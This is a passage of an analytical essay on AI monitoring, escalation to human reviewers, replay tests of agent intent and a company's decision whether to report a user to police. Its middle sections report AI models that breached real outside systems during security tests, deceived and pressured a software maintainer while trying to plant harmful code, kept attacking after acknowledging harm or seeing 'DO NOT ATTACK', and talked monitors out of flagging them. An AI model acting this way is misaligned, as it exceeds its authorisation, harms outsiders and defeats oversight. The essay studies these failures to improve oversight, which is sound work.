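The most relevant results come from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks and ran 20 combinations of models and agent software on each version. When the goal was missing, the agents completed only 14% of the tasks, compared with 77% with full instructions. When a restriction was missing, such as a ban on reading certain files, they completed 78%, but every completed run broke the restriction.

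Huang and colleagues estimated how the success rate would have changed if the agents that asked for clarification had then received full instructions. It would have risen by 24 percentage points for tasks with a missing goal, but by only 3 points for tasks with a missing restriction. An agent has a reason to ask about a missing goal because it can't work without one, but it can keep working when a restriction is missing.

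Nobody had told the agents about these restrictions, so the violations aren't evidence of recklessness. But they suggest that a monitor can't rely on an agent to ask about the limits of its permission. The monitor has to ask about those limits itself, particularly when the agent is working smoothly.

Training helps models notice that context is missing and ask for it. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and found that it asked better ones and solved more tasks, including in a field it hadn't trained on. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked a question after 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. These tests reward questions that help finish a task, but a monitor would need training on questions that could change its verdict.

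### What asking costs

A monitor can't rely on asking if the harm would happen before the answer arrived and the monitor can't hold the action in the meantime. The shared branch can safely wait until the programmer wakes up. But if an agent is already sending out customers' data, the monitor should stop it before anyone looks for the right person to ask. Even when there's no time to ask someone, there is often time to check a record.

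Each unnecessary question takes a few seconds and can make the answers to later ones less reliable. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who supervise several agents also have to choose which one to answer first. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, scheduling the agents' questions together cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

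Often the monitor doesn't need to ask for more context. OpenAI found that after its reviewer rejected an action, Codex reached an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. Asking is a poor choice when the agent has a safe alternative that serves the user almost as well.

Gathering context also intrudes on people's privacy, and most of those people are innocent. The monitor in the earlier example caught 90 real threats. If it fetched the full history of everyone it flagged, it would also open the conversations of up to 999 harmless people, about 11 for each real threat. It could limit the intrusion by searching for one fact, such as whether the man who wrote "I'll burn that place down" has mentioned a warehouse or petrol before.

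OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes systems that analyse information without showing it to staff, discard it afterwards and keep only narrow signals of abuse. This protects people from curious employees and from leaks. But if the system wrongly records a joke as abuse, the deleted conversation may have been the user's best evidence of the mistake. Verified-access programmes can require users to give up some privacy. Anthropic, for example, requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

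Privacy should rule out a search that couldn't change the verdict or is broader than the verdict requires. It is also a strong reason not to question other people about a user. Asking the warehouse worker's former colleague whether he is serious would reveal something he told a chatbot in private, and might keep him from getting his next job even if he was only venting. Asking could be justified if a fire seemed likely, but not for every flag.

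Finally, a question can warn a suspect. An intruder who is asked whether he has permission learns that his request attracted attention. He can split his next request into harmless-looking parts or move to another service, and if answering "yes" gets a request approved, he can tell others. The share of intruders who lie may then rise above 43%, so a company has to keep measuring it. A monitor should avoid questioning a user when the company needs to keep watching him, for example to find out which other accounts he controls. It can check the records without his knowledge. The warning matters much less if the monitor would otherwise block the request, because he would learn almost as much from the block.

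## When does escalation to a human reviewer help?

If a monitor can't get the missing fact, it can pass the case to a person, but this makes the result worse if the reviewer adds nothing. In the shared branch example, with its 10% chance of harm, the average loss is 10 for allowing the deletion and 4.5 for blocking it, and a review adds 3. If the reviewer sees the same transcript as the monitor and judges it no better, she will also block the deletion, for a total loss of 7.5 instead of the 4.5 from blocking it without a review.

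A reviewer doesn't have to be perfect to be worth consulting. If she allows a share *m* of the harmful deletions and blocks a share *b* of the harmless ones, escalation costs

3 + 10*m* + 4.5*b*.

That comes to about 3.7 if she gets 5% of each kind wrong. At 10% it is 4.45, which is barely better than blocking, and at 20% it is 5.9.

A review helps only if the reviewer sees more than the monitor, judges the same evidence better, or has authority that the monitor lacks. OpenAI's reviewers of violent chats can see the surrounding conversation. A security engineer may understand a strange command better than the monitor does. The programmer knows what she meant by "clean up", and she also has authority. If she decides now that the agent can delete the branch, it has permission to do so, whatever she meant this morning.

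### Which cases to pass on

Chow's rule, in its usual form, gives every abstention the same penalty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with one based on the mistakes of whoever decides next, and called the result learning to defer. Their model either gives a verdict or passes the case to a person, who may have information the model lacks. They proved that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case.

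Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide these cases itself, despite its doubts, instead of passing them to the doctor.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best rule for when all mistakes are equally bad. Let *Y* be the correct label, *M* the person's answer and *x* what the machine sees. The machine should pass on the case when

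max over *y* of P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*M* = *Y* | *x*).

A monitor should escalate a case when a human reviewer is more likely to be right than the monitor's best guess. Suppose a monitor estimates a 90% chance that a deletion is harmless, and a programmer reviewing it would be right 99% of the time. The monitor should escalate the deletion. Now suppose its best guess about a message has only a 65% chance of being right, but the message is in a dialect that none of the reviewers speak, and they would be right 55% of the time. The monitor should decide that case itself, even though it is less certain about the message than about the deletion. If some mistakes are worse than others, the monitor should compare expected losses instead.

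The right side is hard to estimate because the monitor can't see the reviewer's extra information. It has to use past cases to learn where reviewers did well, and for that it needs both their answers and the correct ones. But nobody may ever find out what the writer of a threatening message intended. A company can partly get around this by planting cases with known answers in the review queue.

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. One of their simulated reviewers knew the right label for 75% of tweets in African-American English and 90% of the others, and guessed on the rest. The classifier alone was right 89.5% of the time, and the classifier and reviewer together were right 92.9% of the time. A simpler method, which compared separate confidence estimates for the classifier and the reviewer, reached 92.4%.

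In the same experiment, the classifier's false positive rate was about 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. A different simulated reviewer, equally accurate for both groups, had a gap of only 3 points. But when the simpler method divided the tweets between the classifier and this reviewer, the gap rose to 45 points. A company therefore can't assume that fair reviewers will make its system fairer, and has to measure the whole system's error rates for each group.

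### Passing cases to a stronger model

A monitor can also escalate to a better model, which is cheaper than a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) studies models that judge which of two AI-written answers people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, and its answer is used only if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest one isn't confident enough either, none of them decides.

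The models' own probabilities overstated how often people would agree with them, so Jung and colleagues had each model judge a case several times, each time after reading a different set of example judgements, and averaged the results. If the judgements conflicted, the confidence fell. They then used about 500 human-labelled cases to set each model's threshold, by a procedure much like Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

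When GPT-4 judged every case in a set of real chatbot conversations, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain of models judged 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, close to the method's guaranteed rate of 90%. GPT-4 made 17.5% of those judgements. With a target of 80% and one judgement per model, the chain judged 78% of cases and cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone. These models are old, but the method works with any models that can rank their own confidence.

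The guarantee covers only agreement with human labels. That is enough if the question is which answer people prefer, but it doesn't show that the people were right. Each model in the chain also gets the same text, so a stronger model may judge it better but has no additional facts.

A person still has to decide the cases that every model escalated. Jung and colleagues collected several human judgements per case and found that an average of 90% of people agreed with the majority on the cases the models had judged, but only 82% did on the rest. The human reviewer therefore receives the cases that people are more likely to disagree about, and needs more information than the models had.

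### How well do people review commands?

In the largest test of people in this role, 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic published the experiment when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the planted command did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

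Anthropic also reported how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check, since they refused six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. If they could instead have overruled auto mode's blocks, they might have let through 800 dangerous commands. People would probably read a prompt more carefully, though, if it included a warning that a classifier had blocked the command.

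In the branch example, if a reviewer approved 86% of harmful deletions, escalation would have a loss of at least 11.6, compared with 10 for allowing the deletion without asking anyone.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. They may have been tired, or they may have learned that the prompts were nearly always harmless. The remedy depends on the cause, because a break helps with tiredness but doesn't make harmless prompts any rarer. Some of the drop could also come from comparing different people, if the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

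There are good reasons not to take 13.6% as a general measure of human review. Anthropic was testing its own product, on an artificial project where the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also gave no figure for how many harmless commands either side blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (The 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured in March makes that an unlikely explanation.)

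A similar pattern appeared in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all Americans from outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. The prompts described each action in plain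 language, and a far larger share of them deserved a refusal than in ordinary coding.

In another group, a model approved eight actions itself and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This was nearly ideal escalation, yet participants approved those seven actions 46% of the time. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. For example, 84% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted this as overreach because the task hadn't included it, but a user who knowingly agrees to the call has authorised it. Approvals of the other six are more worrying. For instance, 36% of participants let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

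Claude Code users reject 3% of single commands and 39% of plans, but these rates don't show how well users detect danger. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject 0.1% of commands, so users who reject 3% could still be reviewing very carefully.

### When the danger isn't in the command

The planted commands were visibly dangerous, so both the testers and the classifier had a fair chance of recognizing them. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant prompts wear people down but asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. He described a software package whose instructions tell an agent to fetch some files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly sends data out. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this, and a person who read only the command would probably approve it too.

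*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of case with 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one of them the tool that the command ran would also delete or overwrite a file it shouldn't touch. Auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked few commands of either kind, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

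Wu and colleagues built a system that runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, gives a language model a short report of what changed, and then keeps or undoes the result. With the report, the model blocked 84% of the harmful commands and 1% of the harmless ones. The same model blocked 62% of the harmless ones without the report, even though it could read the whole dialogue. Being stricter couldn't help much, because the harmful and harmless commands in each pair looked alike until the model saw their effects.

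Evidence didn't make up for poor judgement, however. When a weaker model received the same reports, it blocked far fewer harmless commands, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. These reviewers were models, so the exact figures may not carry over to people, but people also have trouble when they are given too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative approval prompts had contributed to 31 of the 290 reported incidents it examined.

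### How many cases can reviewers handle?

The hypothetical monitor flags 1,089 of 100,000 messages, and 90 of the flagged messages are real threats. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case, six hours a day, can handle 72 cases a day. If the 100,000 messages are one day's traffic, the company needs 16 reviewers to check every flagged message.

Five reviewers can handle only 360 cases a day, so the queue grows by 729 a day. After a week, more than 5,000 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait about two weeks if the reviewers take them in order. They could keep up by spending 99 seconds on each case, but that may not be enough time to find the fact the monitor lacked. About 92% of the cases they read would also be harmless, and people tend to stop reading carefully when most cases are harmless.

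If software could check the records first and remove 80% of the false alarms without losing any threats, the reviewers would receive about 290 cases a day. Five people could handle that many, and almost a third of the cases would be real threats. This is a good reason for OpenAI to run automated investigation before involving its human responders.

The length of the queue should also affect what the monitor passes on. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that answers questions and can refer them to experts. If *h* is the chance that its answer is right, *c* the cost of a wrong answer and *M*(*b*) the full cost of adding a case to a queue of *b* others, the system should refer the question when

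*c*(1 − *h*) > *M*(*b*).

*M* includes the expert's time and the extra delay for everyone else. In the branch example, a review carries a loss of 3 when nobody is waiting. If one more case would also cause 2 units of delay, the loss rises to 5, and the monitor should instead block the deletion, which carries a loss of 4.5.

The model assumes that experts are always right and that delay is equally harmful in every case. Neither assumption holds for threats. A message from a man with a can of petrol is far more urgent than a doubtful joke, so the company should review it first. But Saketos and colleagues capture another problem well, because their system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. It therefore has to refer some questions early on to find out how reliable it is. Similarly, a monitor that never escalates its confident verdicts has no way to discover when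 they are wrong.

Reviewers also become less accurate during the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that earlier methods treat human accuracy as constant, and cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when about 50 was typical. Their system counts the cases a reviewer has handled, so it may send her a hard case in the morning and leave a similar one to the machine in the evening. It beat methods that ignored fatigue, but the fatigue was simulated, so a company would have to measure how quickly its own reviewers' accuracy declines.

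### What an escalation should contain

Many permission prompts give people little to work with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some that ask only "Allow this action?", which leaves the user more or less guessing. A useful escalation names the missing fact, explains why it matters and says what will happen after each answer. For the shared branch, it might read:

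> The agent wants to delete the branch "payments-draft" from the team's server. Priya changed it yesterday, and the server has no other copy of her work. You asked the agent to "clean up", which may have meant only your own files. Did you mean to include this branch? If you did, the agent will delete it, and nobody will be able to restore it from the server. If not, the agent will leave all shared branches alone. The agent won't delete the branch until you answer.

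The programmer can answer this in a few seconds without working out what the command does. She also learns that doing nothing is safe, so she has no reason to click "yes" just to get the agent moving again.

The line about whether anyone can restore the branch matters because people already look for it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. But 77% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain greater privileges. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether a user can undo an action and give stronger warnings for actions that are harder to reverse.

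The scope of a "no" should also be clear. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. In the example, "no" covers all shared branches, so the agent can't treat it as refusing only one command and try the next branch.

An escalation about a person's message needs the same parts, but the reviewer usually can't supply the missing fact from memory. The monitor should say what it has checked and what it couldn't see. If it tells the reviewer that the warehouse worker's account has no earlier messages, she won't spend five minutes searching for them. If it tells her that he mentioned buying petrol an hour ago, she knows why the case can't wait. If the monitor can't name any fact that would change what happens next, it should decide the case itself.

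## Can an AI agent's intent be tested by changing what it is told?

A developer can test whether a fact affects what an AI agent does by keeping the transcript up to a chosen point, changing that fact in it, and running the model again from there. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the developer repeats this many times and counts how often the agent still takes the action. A comparable test is impossible with the sacked warehouse worker, because nobody can return him to the moment before he wrote "I'll burn that place down", tell him that the night manager will read it, and see whether he still sends it.

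Investigators used this method in 2026 after AI models attacked real systems during security tests. Their results support different conclusions about intent depending on how "intent" is defined.

### A definition that a replay can test

In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. For example, if the agent would not act when the outcome was going to happen anyway, the outcome was its reason for acting. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues adapted this definition in 2024 so that researchers could infer the intentions of machine-learning systems from their behaviour.

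Suppose two agents each delete a shared branch that holds a colleague's only copy of her work. The tidy agent values a shorter list of branches at 10 and doesn't care about the work. The saboteur values destroying the work at 10 and doesn't care about the list. Issuing the command has a value of -1 for both agents, so deleting the branch is worth 9 to each and leaving it alone is worth 0.

Now suppose someone has already corrupted the colleague's files beyond repair, but the branch is still on the list. The saboteur gets its 10 without doing anything, so it leaves the branch alone. The tidy agent still gains 9 by deleting it.

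| | Nothing changed | The branch will disappear anyway | The work is already lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy agent | deletes | does nothing | deletes |
| Saboteur | deletes | does nothing | does nothing |

Both agents intended to remove the branch, but only the saboteur intended to destroy the work. (The full definition can hold several outcomes fixed at once, because an agent with two reasons may still act when one of them no longer applies.) Intent depends on what the agent believes, so a replay has to change what the agent is told, not just what is true.

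A different replay tests whether the agent would avoid a harm it knew about. Imagine a careful agent that also values a short list at 10 but counts the loss of the work as −50. If it thinks there is a 5% chance of that loss, deleting is worth 6.5, so it deletes. Once it learns that the loss is certain, deleting is worth −41, so it stops. The tidy agent and the saboteur still delete. This replay separates careful agents from the rest, but it can't distinguish an agent that wants the harm from one that doesn't mind it. Most of the 2026 replays were of this kind.

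### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic found four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Each model's task was to attack a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The testers had asked for an attack on a practice target, but the same attack on an outside organisation's system was serious misconduct. It was impossible to tell from the instructions alone which kind of system a model was attacking, and they falsely implied that it could only be a practice target.

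In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. In September, it conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model released in June. Anthropic showed the evidence from the run to separate copies of the model, each piece on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. In 72% it treated what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it ignored whether the system was real.

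That comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies hadn't read the instructions. A model that has just been told there is no internet has a reason to doubt what looks like the internet. But the instructions can't explain why the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility up to about 88% of the time. Hundreds of actions later, it almost never did, even though it had seen more evidence that the systems were real.

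Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed itself, adding stronger signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

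Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the target in about two-thirds of replays, with or without an added record showing that the business was years old. Information about permission did change its behavior. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading of pages. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

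### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its testers had deliberately left internet access on and had disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting outsiders in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

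In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run from just before a key step of the attack. A long task can exceed what a model can read at once, so the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited this summary, first replacing words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that the maintainer was fictional, and then making as many as 16 further changes.

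Some of the changes supplied evidence, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise or that the model's connections reached the live internet. Others stated the conclusion, such as that the attack would affect real people or that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets. The researchers ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no changes to all 16, for a total of 225 runs. Another model simulated the results of the tested model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

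With all 16 changes in place, Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in all 25 runs, so its true attack rate under those conditions was very probably above 88%. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still carried on in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned the model directly at the same point. With about four changes, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The same model, given the same summary and left to continue its task, attacked anyway. Five other models also frequently attacked in conditions where they said doing so would harm real people, but the newest Claude model in the comparison, Opus 5.5, never did. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and behaviour clearly differed in just three models.

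### What the replays show about intent

In these replays, the researchers told the model about a harm, and it didn't stop. By the formal definition, that isn't evidence that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt the maintainer, because a model that cared only about the flag and a model that enjoyed harming strangers could both have attacked 25 times out of 25. To distinguish them, the researchers would have to tell the model that it already had the flag and see whether it still attacked.

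Some of Anthropic's results come close to that test. In one incident, an internal research model lost access to its practice target and then attacked its neighbours on the network. When Anthropic replayed the incident and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing the target. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work. Neither model behaved as if it had any use for the attack beyond completing the exercise.

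One of the 16 changes in AISI's replays, a statement that the attack would not get the model to the flag, complicates this explanation for Mythos 5. A model that believed the statement and was attacking only to reach the flag should have stopped attacking. Mythos 5 may not have believed it, since the edited summary still listed further steps of the attack as the plan, and in at least one run the model's reasoning dwelt on the contradictions.

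The model may also have carried on simply because it had already started. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three turns of its own work followed the reminder. Such momentum doesn't fit the formal definition well, because the definition assumes that an agent weighs outcomes each time it acts. Both sets of replays also tested whether the model would stop an attack, which momentum may make harder than not starting one.

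### Objections to replays

In a replay, a model may correctly suspect that it is in a test, which can distort the result in either direction. It has less reason to hold back if it thinks the victim is fictional, and more if it thinks somebody is testing its ethics. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of simulated command results in only 9% of the replays, so suspicion probably doesn't explain its behaviour.

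A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a bigger problem when comparing models. In a second experiment, with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often, so they may be better behaved or better at recognizing tests.

Comparing replays of the same model avoids part of this difficulty, because suspicion of a test can't explain a difference between the replays if it is present both with and without the altered fact. But the altered fact can itself arouse suspicion. For example, repeated assurances in a summary that someone is real might look like a test.

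A second objection is that a model's stated reasoning may not drive its behaviour, and there is good evidence for this. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One argument was that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. Honest confusion would presumably have also produced some invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

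Anthropic also examined Mythos 5 with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real. These translations can contain fabricated content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

A replay mostly counts actions, so the finding that the attack rate didn't fall doesn't depend on the model being honest about its reasons. The claim that the model knew about the harm when it attacked does rely on its answers to questions, and those answers vary with how the question is presented. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, and 13% otherwise.

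A model's stated reasoning is still useful, but it should count for more when it incriminates the model than when it excuses it. One of Anthropic's own monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Removing the internal research model's reasoning made the monitor flag less, because it detected the harm only where the model had described it.

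The third objection is that a replay shows what a model tends to do, not what happened in one run. The internal research model eventually recognised the name of the real company it was attacking and stopped, which looks like conscience. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run may have been lucky. But the model still decided to stop in that run, and the low rate doesn't establish why.

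How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone assigning blame for one act needs to know what caused it, but a developer deciding whether to retrain or withdraw a model needs to know how the model tends to behave, because every copy shares that tendency.

### Is "recklessness" a better word?

Anthropic calls the conduct reckless, meaning that the models kept trying to solve their task even when this could lead to harm. The legal term is narrower because it requires the person to be aware of the risk and disregard it. A model can be reckless in Anthropic's sense without having noticed any risk.

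If its answers are reliable, Mythos 5 fits the legal meaning fairly well at the start of its attack, because it acknowledged that real systems might be affected and went ahead anyway. By the time it released its harmful code, it almost never acknowledged this risk, though it did again in around 30% of its answers near the end of the run. For much of the attack, it resembled someone who had talked himself out of a justified worry. It never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

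The risk with Opus 4.7 was that nobody had given it permission to attack. Whether it had permission came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays, so "careless" may be more accurate than "reckless". When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it had no such authority.

The harm is therefore usually better described as reckless, although the models plainly intended the break-ins. For a developer, knowing what changed the behaviour is more useful than either label. Telling Opus 4.7 that access was forbidden worked, while telling it that its target was real had no effect, so clearer limits would have protected that company better than a more realistic description of the target.

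### Why replays suit an investigation better than a live decision

AISI detected its incident on 28 July and published the replays on 23 October. Its researchers needed the full transcript, access to the model's reasoning, simulated tools and 225 runs of up to 50 turns for each model. A monitor that has to approve a command within seconds can't do this, but it can use an investigation's findings. For example, the finding that reminders wear off within a few turns is a reason to repeat the task's limits just before a risky action.

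A monitor with little time could run a quick version of the test by pausing the agent and asking a copy of it whether the next step would harm anyone. In AISI's incident, this would probably have given false reassurance, because without the added facts Mythos 5 usually failed to say that the attack was harmful and out of scope.

The main obstacle is that a monitor lacks the deciding fact, and faster computers wouldn't supply it. The investigators knew the maintainer was real, so they could tell the model and see what it did. When an agent is about to delete the shared branch, a monitor could run a copy of the agent and tell it that the branch holds the only version of a colleague's work. If the copy deletes the branch anyway, that shows the agent is careless with other people's work. The monitor would still have to check the server to find out whether the branch holds that work, and ask the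 programmer whether she agreed to the deletion.

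## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

Researchers can rerun an AI agent with a fact changed, but a company worried about a user can see only what he has typed. The police can visit his home, check whether he has a gun and talk to his family, so reporting him may be the only way to get the deciding facts. It also exposes him to a police visit, and perhaps arrest, over something he wrote in private. OpenAI faced this choice in June 2025 over a user in Canada and decided against calling the police.

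### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. According to the authorities, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then fatally shot five students and a teacher at the local secondary school. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reported 27 wounded.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. According to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI made no referral, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting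 banned users missed. The company discovered it only after her name became public. In April, chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police (NPR, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026).

These facts come from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent them. How it reached the decision is disputed. Families of seven victims sued the company in April, 30 people who were at the school sued in September, and the province sued later that month. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that its leaders overruled them.

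The September lawsuits blame the team that handles public relations under Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*, Bond (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and said that public relations played no part. The remarks Bond quotes don't address whether any investigator recommended a referral. Weichel (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* that no court has tested the allegations.

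Whether the investigators asked for a call to the RCMP matters to anyone designing a monitor. If they did, the classifier and the reviewers both worked, and a better classifier would have changed nothing. If they didn't, either they misread the chats or the chats didn't contain enough to justify a call. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has never released the conversations and, according to the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, refused to give them to her government.

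The reviewers also couldn't see Van Rootselaar's life outside ChatGPT. When OpenAI asked the US court to send the lawsuits to Canada, it argued that police officers, mental-health providers and school officials in British Columbia hold much of the evidence about what caused the attack (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). OpenAI has an interest in spreading the responsibility, but these people are the most likely to have known what its reviewers didn't. What they knew in June 2025 affects how much a call would have achieved, because police would treat a tip about gun violence differently if they already had concerns about the person.

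When a company bans an account without telling anyone, it also can no longer see what the user does, and nobody else starts watching. If the user opens a new account and the company fails to connect it with the old one, its reviewers have to start again without the history that worried them.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company's criteria now allow for a user who poses a risk of imminent violence but never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Those details make a plan easy to recognise from text, but a person planning an attack does not need to type them all.

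Suppose the man who lost his job at the warehouse tells a chatbot that he'll burn the place down and has bought petrol. He has given a target and a means but no date. A reviewer who needed all three couldn't refer him, but the new criteria would let her do so if the rest of the conversation suggested he might act soon.

OpenAI still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, so it has changed the evidence a reviewer needs more than the kind of danger she looks for. It's unclear how strictly OpenAI applies the word "imminent", because it says it would now report the account it banned, even though the attack came eight months after the ban.

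O'Leary wrote 16 days after the shooting that outside experts had begun helping OpenAI refine its criteria "several months ago", so at least some of this work came before the attack. If OpenAI had already lowered its reporting threshold before the attack, it could have reviewed again the accounts it had banned while the old threshold applied. Any company that lowers its threshold should do this, because it already has a list of people who worried its reviewers.

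In April 2026 OpenAI published the stages a case goes through. Automated tools flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer dismisses it, acts against the account or passes it on for closer human review. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate in depth. They assess the overall risk against structured criteria and consult mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. A user can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a report to the police.

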